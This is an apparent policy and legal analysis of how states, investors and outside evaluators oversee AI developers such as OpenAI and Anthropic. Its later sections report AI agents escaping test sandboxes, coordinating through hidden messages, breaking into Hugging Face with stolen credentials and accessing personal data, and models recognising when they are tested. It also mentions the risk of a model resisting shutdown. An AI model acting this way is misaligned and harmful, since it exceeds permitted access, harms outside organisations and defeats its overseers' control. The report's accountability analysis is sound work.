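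OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would keep control. Delaware attributes the reversal to pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. OpenAI didn't accept that its restructuring broke the law. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", and that many of the arguments in a petition against it would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

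The attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety. In September 2025, they wrote to the company about a 16-year-old whose parents said the chatbot had encouraged his suicide, and about a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. They told OpenAI that safety was not negotiable and asked for details of its precautions. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, promised to address their concerns, and the company announced parental controls the same week, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). The parents' lawsuit may have influenced OpenAI as much as the review did, but the company had an unusually strong reason to cooperate while the two offices could still obstruct its plan.

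### What California and Delaware required

California signed its memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The agreement with the California Attorney General contains these main conditions:

- **Control:** The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of stock, so the Foundation keeps it even if its financial stake shrinks.
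- **Safety:** The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. A contract gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an approval right over the company's actions in this area.
- **Separate directors:** The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
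- **Independence:** Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who qualifies.
- **Disclosure:** The company must publish a report on its mission every year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- **Enforcement:** The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

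Jennings's statement of no objection came with similar commitments on control, safety and separate directors. OpenAI must also give her advance notice of significant governance changes.

The restructuring gave the Foundation a 26% stake, which was worth about $130 billion. Neither document sets the stake's size. In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the old cap, a claim that might have been worth far more than the stake or nothing at all. California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, while Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it.

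The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will encourage the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

The conditions have other gaps. For example, the rule that directors consider only the mission doesn't cover lobbying. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation holds 26% of the stock, so removing a director over its opposition would take about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, if every share counted equally.

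The memorandum sets no fines, and if OpenAI broke it, Bonta would have to ask a judge for an order. But it gives him specific promises to cite, whereas in an ordinary charity case he would have to show that directors had breached broad duties of care and loyalty. He can also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting those duties, for instance if they kept people on the company's board who were undermining the mission.

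### Compliance after one year

The condition on separate directors is the easiest to check. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. With him and Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, it had the two separate directors that Delaware required. California's wording is less clear because it refers to "at least one current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Christiano wasn't on the board then, but even OpenAI's critics accept that his appointment met the condition.

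The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Two of them, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published for the deal's first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids fragmented governance.

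The critics seem right about the intent. If the nine shared directors approve a plan for the company, Kolter and Christiano can't outvote them at the Foundation. The two have more influence on the smaller safety committee. California requires the shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

Conflicts of interest are harder to judge. The *Report Card* says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned Cerebras stock. It also cites court filings that show Altman with stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It calls this self-dealing. The memorandum requires strong conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't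 ban such contracts. Whether the Cerebras contract broke any rule depends on whether the three men disclosed their interests and stayed out of the decision.

Some of the report card's other criticisms go further than the memorandum. The report card says the Foundation must properly staff its safety committee. The memorandum gives the Foundation a right to the company's staff, research and services without charge, and the final say on what it reasonably needs. If the Foundation asked for very little, it would be supervising badly, but it might not be breaking the agreement. The report card also criticises OpenAI for closing several safety teams, including the one responsible for preparedness, and for dropping safety from its mission statement. California tied the company to the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere wouldn't necessarily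 breach the agreement.

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days, so the episode mostly supports Weissman's view. A year after the deal, there is no publicly known case of the Foundation overruling the company, though Bonta and Jennings may know of one from their private meetings with OpenAI.

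### The state lawsuits of 2026

By the deal's first anniversary, state officials were using a different set of powers against OpenAI. Consumer protection law bars any company from deceiving or mistreating the public, whatever its legal form. In September 2025, Bonta had already warned OpenAI that consumer, antitrust and criminal laws all applied to it. In 2026, the states took these steps:

| State | Date | Action | Main subject |
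|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June; further motion 28 September | Suit against OpenAI and Altman; request for a temporary injunction | ChatGPT's safety, children and new models |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | Eight separate suits | Harm to children and other vulnerable users |
| Texas | October | Suit against OpenAI and Altman | Harmful advice and addiction among children |
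| Delaware | Reported 2 November | Investigative subpoena | The Hugging Face attack |
| California | 16 November | Suit against OpenAI and its Foundation | Development and testing of dangerous models |

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits of 14 October share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits also resemble the child-safety claims that Meta settled in August for up to $18 billion. Their central accusation, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) summarise it in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes similar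 allegations.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and served a subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice said it wanted to know about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models more generally. Bonta sued on 16 November.

The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

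OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California says OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The dispute is over Bonta's allegations that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed, and that its assurances to the public were deceptive. No court had ruled on any of this by 17 November.

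OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point, since Bonta had joined other attorneys general in a letter to Congress about incidents at several labs. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's testing was adequate or its statements true.

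The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. The complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA (2026), says the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. If the complaint is right, the year of scheduled meetings under the memorandum did not give Bonta's office the information it needed when something went wrong.

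Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits it gained through misconduct. He also wants penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if each misleading statement or each person misled counted as a violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines, because it could prevent another escape.

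Bonta doesn't accuse the Foundation's directors of breaching their charitable duties in either of his claims, although the Foundation is a defendant. His reasons aren't public, but consumer law has some advantages for him because it sets fixed penalties and lets him challenge OpenAI's conduct without proving what each director knew. The memorandum reserves his other rights, so he could still bring a case under charity law.

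The same consumer laws apply to companies without a charitable parent. In January 2026, Bonta announced an investigation into the use of Grok, xAI's model, to make sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

The office of Delaware Attorney General Jennings has also served OpenAI with a subpoena, a year after approving its restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2 November 2026). A subpoena compels a company to provide information and is not an accusation. But Delaware's power over the nonprofit's directors gives this inquiry more weight than one by most other states.

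Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made the most drastic request. In September he asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. He also wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to warn users of the risks every time they log in. His motion quotes OpenAI's executives against the company. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he described the request as an answer to the executives' calls for governments to "tie them to the mast".

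A party seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Uthmeier argues that because Florida's consumer law expressly allows injunctions, the state needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning the case, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

Even if the judge accepts that, the development ban looks like the hardest part to win. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a Florida court would be restricting research there, mostly under a law against deceptive and unfair trade. The limits on ChatGPT's use by children in Florida are much closer to what such a law usually covers.

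OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments had an important role in setting safety standards. It has also denied responsibility for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University; the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. In September, a federal judge sent Uthmeier's suit back to state court, deciding only which court should hear the case (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A *Wall Street Journal* report from late October, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times), mentions the injunction request but no decision on it.

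### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a private citizen. He had co-founded the nonprofit and helped fund it, then left its board in 2018. In 2024, he sued the company and Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose by taking billions of dollars from Microsoft.

Musk had difficulty establishing standing, the requirement that a person have enough of a stake in a dispute to bring it to court. He was neither an attorney general nor a current director, so he had to rely on his own donations and on promises he said OpenAI's founders had made to him. A donor who gives a university $1 million for scholarships may be able to sue if it spends the money on a stadium, but a donor who gives the same amount with no conditions usually can't sue, even if the university spends it badly.

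In August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a few of Musk's claims. She also refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaim, which accuses him of a "years-long harassment campaign" that included a sham bid for the company's assets (Sophia, 2025, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*). She didn't decide whether that accusation was true. She wrote that the "gamesmanship of both sides is obvious", according to MyBroadband's *Elon Musk must face OpenAI harassment case*.

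The case went to trial in spring 2026 but has not undone OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, which was still in place in December 2026. Filings in the case made information about Altman's outside investments public. The House Oversight Committee has since opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise his business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

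Unlike most other donors, Musk could afford a long case against OpenAI. He also owned a rival AI company that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. That doesn't make his claims wrong, but a private plaintiff can drop or settle a case for reasons unrelated to the public interest. An attorney general can have political motives too, but voters can replace one who neglects a charity.

### Does legal form change what companies do?

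This enforcement assumes that a company's legal form and stated mission can affect its conduct. Lévesque doubts this in her November 2026 study of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute. She finds that all three describe similar public-minded aims but ultimately follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

AI companies' need for capital explains why one would put profit ahead of its mission, but it doesn't show that a company did so in a particular case. To show that, outsiders need a case where the two conflicted, and they need to be able to see which one the company chose.

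Some cases fit Lévesque's conclusion. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove its nonprofit's control of a business that existed to fund the nonprofit's mission. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in all circumstances. Other cases, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, don't fit. Both companies may also have had commercial reasons for caution, but these cases still cast doubt on the word "any" in her conclusion, and it would be easier to defend a claim that financial interests usually prevail.

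Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal form from that of their other differences, such as founders, products and finances. If they behave alike, legal form may not matter, or competition may be strong enough to hide its effect. OpenAI's history is a better test because the same company has had several forms. Altman's quick return in 2023 supports Lévesque's view that money can override formal control.

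Legal form clearly affected who could intervene. Bonta and Jennings were able to stop OpenAI from taking control away from its nonprofit because a charity owned the business. Anthropic's founders and directors did not need either official's approval to design its trust, and Google had no charitable mission for the officials to defend.

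## What investors can see and do

Investors can demand information from an AI company whether or not a charity owns it. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must publish its accounts and describe its risks, and its shareholders can vote, propose changes and sue. These rights exist to protect investors' money, so they help the public mainly when a danger to other people could also lower the share price.

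### What a stock-market listing adds

A private company largely decides what to tell outsiders, while a listed company must publish annual accounts audited by an outside firm and quarterly accounts that normally get a lighter review. It must also describe its main "risk factors" and announce certain events, such as a chief executive's departure, within four business days. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the regular reports, and knowingly making a false certification is a crime.

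The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a company to clarify its prospectus, but it doesn't verify the contents. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that the SEC had neither approved the shares nor judged whether the document was accurate. The main deterrent to lying is the threat of a later lawsuit or enforcement action.

Financial information can still quickly change how investors value a company. Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company gave some financial details at an investor event.

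### Why Anthropic's losses look so different

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Its operating loss over nine months was $1.26 billion. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. The table uses the nine-month and third-quarter figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, and subtracting the third-quarter figures from the nine-month figures gives the breakdown for the first half.

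| Billions of dollars | January–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Charges for the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments | 72.4 | 21.9 | 94.3 |
| Other losses | 7.7 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104.0 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.)

The largest item arose because Anthropic became more valuable. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may take ten shares instead of repayment. If the shares rise from $10 to $25, the investor's claim is worth $250, and the company records the extra $150 as a loss even though it has paid nothing. Anthropic's valuation rose by about the same proportion between February and May, from $380 billion to $965 billion. The charge is a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company,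 but it is little help in judging whether Anthropic earns more from Claude than it spends.

The operating loss is a better guide to that, though unusual items affect it too. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Third-quarter costs included about $2 billion for matching charitable donations, which used no cash, and $5 billion for computing bought at short notice at unusually high prices. Anthropic's preferred "adjusted" figure leaves out the donations and the stock it pays employees, though that stock is a real expense for shareholders. Leaving out both raises the margin from -3% to 15%.

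Mowshowitz seems too generous in calling Anthropic profitable based on its cash flow, because cash flow is a poor guide to future bills. About $70 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments fell due in the year after September, and Sacra puts the cash, short-term investments and credit available to pay them at $146.6 billion. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion in future revenue. Most pay by usage, so Anthropic could run short of money if their use stopped growing. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected it to return to profit for a quarter or two and then lose money again, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

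The accounts are also useful to people who will never own the shares. Anthropic estimated that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue over the nine months. Fully enforcing its rules would put that revenue, about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at risk. The figure helps regulators judge how strongly the company is tempted to overlook violations, and a safety report would be unlikely to include it.

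### What the prospectus discloses about safety

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Many describe possible events, such as a model resisting shutdown or helping someone build a weapon. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

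Some of the disclosures describe actual events. Anthropic delayed training its next flagship model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft. It also disclosed that four models had escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. A mistake during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. There it changed settings and accessed someone's personal data.

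Anthropic had probably already disclosed these failures when it announced three breaches in July and a fourth in September, though NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described them as previously undisclosed. If so, listing may have added detail about the breaches but wasn't needed to reveal them. The prospectus doesn't name the organisations Anthropic's models entered.

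Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, found no figure for safety spending in Anthropic's confidential draft filing. Anthropic had separately said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. In the draft, the company acknowledged that models may recognise when they are being tested, which significantly limits how well it can judge their safety. That should make investors more sceptical of the test results Anthropic publishes.

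Securities law generally requires a company to disclose information that is "material", meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A failed test that almost harmed a hospital might not qualify if it cost a company with $33 billion in revenue very little. No general rule makes a listed developer publish its test results, its near misses or the releases its executives decided against. The SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents deals with threats to a company's own systems and data, so it is poorly suited to cases where a company's model breaks out and attacks someone else.

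### Circular investment: Amazon and OpenAI

OpenAI and Amazon announced a deal in February 2026 that shows how circular investment works. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and making the rest conditional. In the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud computing, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026). The money moves as follows:

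1. Amazon pays OpenAI $15 billion for shares. Amazon now has an investment instead of cash, and OpenAI has cash to spend. Neither records revenue.
2. OpenAI pays Amazon for computing. If it spread the additional $100 billion evenly, it would pay $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's first payment would cover a little over 14 months.
3. Amazon records those payments as revenue when it supplies the computing, and OpenAI records them as an expense.
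4. If other investors later pay more for OpenAI's shares, Amazon may also be able to report a gain on its stake.

OpenAI has other money, so nobody can show that it pays Amazon with the same dollars Amazon invested. Amazon also supplies real computing, for which it has to buy chips and electricity and pay staff. The concern is that Amazon's sales figures may make demand look stronger than it would be if customers had to raise all their money elsewhere.

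Investment gains can make a supplier look even healthier. Amazon reported a pretax gain of $9.5 billion from its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025 without selling it. In the same period, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Microsoft had to count part of OpenAI's losses as its own because its 27% stake was so large. Suppliers with similar arrangements can therefore report opposite results.

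Payments to investors can also make up much of a developer's costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft in a year when OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion. An investor that earns more whenever a developer buys more computing is unlikely to press that developer to train fewer models.

If OpenAI's sales disappointed, Amazon could lose orders while its stake fell in value. It could also be left with data centres built for a customer that could no longer pay. Nvidia is exposed in more ways. It has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, in addition to the data-centre guarantee capped at $105 billion. It also owns shares in the cloud company CoreWeave and sells it chips. Under an agreement that runs until April 2032, Nvidia must buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. If demand weakened,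 Nvidia would have to pay CoreWeave more while its own chip sales were falling.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found 972 investment links among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. In deals making up 46.4% of the value, the investor also did business with the company it funded. But the researchers counted the full value of each funding round, including money from unconnected investors, so the figure shows how widespread these relationships are but not how much money returned to the investors.

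Announcements can also exaggerate the sums. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI replaced a plan for up to $100 billion, according to Lider's *Kružne milijarde*.

These deals have a reasonable commercial defence. A supplier may understand a developer's technical needs better than an ordinary investor, and the developer secures scarce computing. Demand from outside the circle is also substantial. OpenAI reported $2 billion in monthly revenue in March 2026, and Anthropic earned 79% of its third-quarter revenue from customers other than its five largest. In iG's *Qual o risco do investimento 'circular' entre empresas de IA* (2026), Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, saw no systemic risk because Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are financially strong. His argument is persuasive for those four companies, but less so for the smaller firms and lenders that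 depend on them.

### Data-centre debt in separate entities

A developer can use a data centre without owning it or borrowing the money to build it. In October 2025, for example, Meta transferred its Hyperion project in Louisiana, which was expected to cost about $27 billion, to a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta kept the other 20%. Meta rents the buildings on an initial four-year lease with options to extend.

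American accounting rules require a company to include another entity's debt in its own accounts if it both controls the activities that matter most to that entity and takes a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta concluded that it didn't have to include the venture's debt. Meta can leave after four years, but this could be expensive because it promised the venture a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount.

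A company can legitimately use a separate entity if it discloses its obligations, though Enron notoriously used such entities to hide its debts. Lenders to a data-centre entity know which asset they are financing and can take the equipment if the rent stops. A young developer may also get equipment on better terms this way. Blackstone and three banks are funding an entity to lease equipment to Anthropic. That entity has Broadcom's guarantee, whereas Amodei told CNBC only that Anthropic hoped to become investment grade, the rating lenders give safer borrowers, "at some point in the future", The Korea Times reported.

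Investors have difficulty adding up everything a company has committed to spend. Long leases appear on the balance sheet only once they begin, and until then they are in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing, of which about $314 billion is purchase commitments and roughly $581 billion is leases, including some that have begun and some that haven't. The total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips and over $20 billion on AMD's, because those deals don't fix an amount. With them, the total would exceed $1 trillion.

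Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it might not get all the computing capacity it had contracted for if its partners couldn't finance the chips. It would then avoid some payments but have fewer models to sell.

### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders who dislike what they read can put a proposal to the annual meeting, such as a request for a report on AI risks. Under SEC rules, they must have owned at least $2,000 of stock for three years or $25,000 for one year. Most proposals are advisory, but directors may prefer to negotiate when a large minority supports one. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple's meeting supported a request by the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI.

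The same result would mean something different at Meta or Alphabet, where the founders' supervoting stock outweighs everyone else's votes. If founders with 51% of the votes opposed a proposal that received 20% of the total vote, about 41% of the other votes would have supported it. Microsoft and Amazon have no majority holder, so their results reflect investors' views more directly. But index fund managers cast many of those votes, and the savers whose money they invest may have different views.

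Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily than before. A company that wanted to exclude one used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. In November 2025, the staff said they would stop answering most of these requests for the coming season of shareholder meetings. A company could instead leave a proposal out after stating that it had a reasonable basis for doing so. The shareholder can still go to court, but few people would pay to sue over an advisory vote.

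Texas went further in 2025 by allowing listed companies based in the state to accept proposals only from shareholders who hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes, and who also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. A union pension fund might meet these conditions, but a small investor with a safety concern could not.

### Suits over misleading statements

Investors can sue when a company misleads them. The Securities Act of 1933 is strictest about the documents used to sell new shares. If Anthropic's prospectus contained a serious falsehood, or left out something the rules required, buyers could sue without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares could defend themselves by showing that they had investigated properly, but the company could not. The legal protection that listed companies normally get for forecasts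 doesn't cover an initial public offering.

This provision, however, compensates investors only for losses below the offering price of $83. Someone who had bought Anthropic shares at the opening price of $111.50 would have lost almost $25 a share by 20 November, when they were trading at about $87, but could have recovered nothing under it. For later statements, investors mostly rely on the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, which requires them to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss.

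A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2018, Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, didn't mention the flaw in its next quarterly reports and told investors that its risk factors hadn't changed materially. A federal appeals court let a lawsuit over those statements proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer that warned its models "might" escape a test, when one already had, could face a similar claim. By describing its breaches, Anthropic probably made itself harder to sue. But accurate warnings protect a company under securities law even if its product later harms people who own no shares.

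In September 2025, the SEC also made it easier for companies to keep such suits out of court. It said it would no longer delay a company's listing over charter or bylaw clauses that send investors' claims to private arbitration, where shareholders usually can't combine their claims and the public learns much less. Delaware changed its law that year and now seems to prohibit these clauses, so they are more realistic for companies chartered elsewhere.

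### Suits over the duty to monitor

Shareholders can also accuse directors of failing to supervise the company. They bring the claim as a derivative suit, so any compensation goes to the company. The standard comes from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a health care company. As Delaware's Supreme Court restated it in 2006, directors are liable if they did one of two things in bad faith:

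- They completely failed to set up any system for learning about important risks.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings that the company was breaking the law.

Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a company must show more than poor judgement, and they rarely succeed. A 2019 case against the ice-cream maker Blue Bell got past the first stage. Contaminated ice cream had killed three people, and the plaintiff alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for hearing about problems. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Model safety seems just as central to a company that sells only AI.

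Anthropic's directors would have a good defence to the first kind of claim, because the board has a safety and risk committee. A plaintiff would probably have to show that the directors saw warnings of illegal conduct and deliberately did nothing. Courts have been reluctant to punish directors for taking legal business risks, even foolish ones. State laws that require developers to follow their own published safety policies could therefore help shareholders too, by making a reckless release illegal.

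Before suing on the company's behalf, shareholders normally have to ask the board to bring the case or show that at least half of the directors couldn't decide fairly whether to bring it. Showing this is harder at Anthropic than at a company whose board is full of the chief executive's friends, because trustees with no financial interest choose most of Anthropic's directors.

Plaintiffs also need evidence of what the directors knew, which they usually get by asking for company records before they sue. In March 2025, Delaware mostly limited these requests to formal documents such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Emails are now much harder to obtain unless the company failed to keep proper minutes. A safety researcher's emailed warning might stay hidden if nobody put it in the board papers.

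The same law made it easier for a company to protect most deals with its controlling shareholder from challenge. The company now needs approval from either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the other shareholders' votes, whereas before it often needed both. This matters most at companies that might trade with or buy their founder's other businesses. Musk is the obvious example, but SpaceX is a Texas company, and if it has adopted the state's 3% minimum shareholding for derivative suits, most of its shareholders can't bring one.

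## Outside evaluators and auditors

Investors and state officials mostly depend on what an AI company writes about its own conduct. Outside evaluators can examine its models and internal records directly, but only if the company gives them access. In 2026, the leading developers gave outside evaluators more access than before, but generally chose who they were and often had a say in what the evaluators could investigate and publish.

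### Tests, investigations and audits

People often use the word "audit" for several different kinds of outside check. A model test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find security flaws. An incident investigation reconstructs a single event from records and interviews. An audit in the strict sense compares a company's conduct with a stated standard and ends in a signed opinion. If a company's staff ignored alarms, an auditor would be more likely than a tester to notice, because the company's model might still do well on every test.

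| | Model test | Incident investigation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider sees | The model and its answers | Records of one event and the staff involved | Policies, logs and decisions over a period |
| Who chooses and pays | Usually the developer chooses; it may pay a fee or offer free use of the model | Usually the developer chooses; some investigators refuse a fee | Usually the developer does both |
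| Who may publish | Depends on the contract; the developer may have to approve | Often the investigator, after the developer has redacted secrets | The auditor signs an opinion, but the details may stay private |

The White House Accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, so its signatories can comply without an audit in this sense.

### Levels of access

An outsider's conclusions can only be as good as their access, which ranges roughly as follows:

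1. **Public use.** Anyone can test a released model with its safeguards on. If it refuses to write malicious code, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it.
2. **Early or unrestricted use.** The developer provides a model before release, or with its safeguards off, so that the tester can measure its underlying abilities.
3. **Raw reasoning.** The tester also reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. This can reveal why a model did something.
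4. **Records and staff.** The outsider reads logs of past activity and questions the employees who know about it.
5. **Employee-equivalent access.** The outsider works inside the company, uses its internal systems and can follow decisions as staff make them.

Evaluators have usually had limited access and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

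Four of the five main American developers have reached the third level at least once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. SpaceX, the fifth developer, didn't take part.

For a thorough incident investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. METR published this proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and an investigation followed.

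### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it didn't intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task alone, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

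Some of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI didn't know it. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another, and agents later reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced on 21 July that its own models were behind the attack.

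### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI then agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

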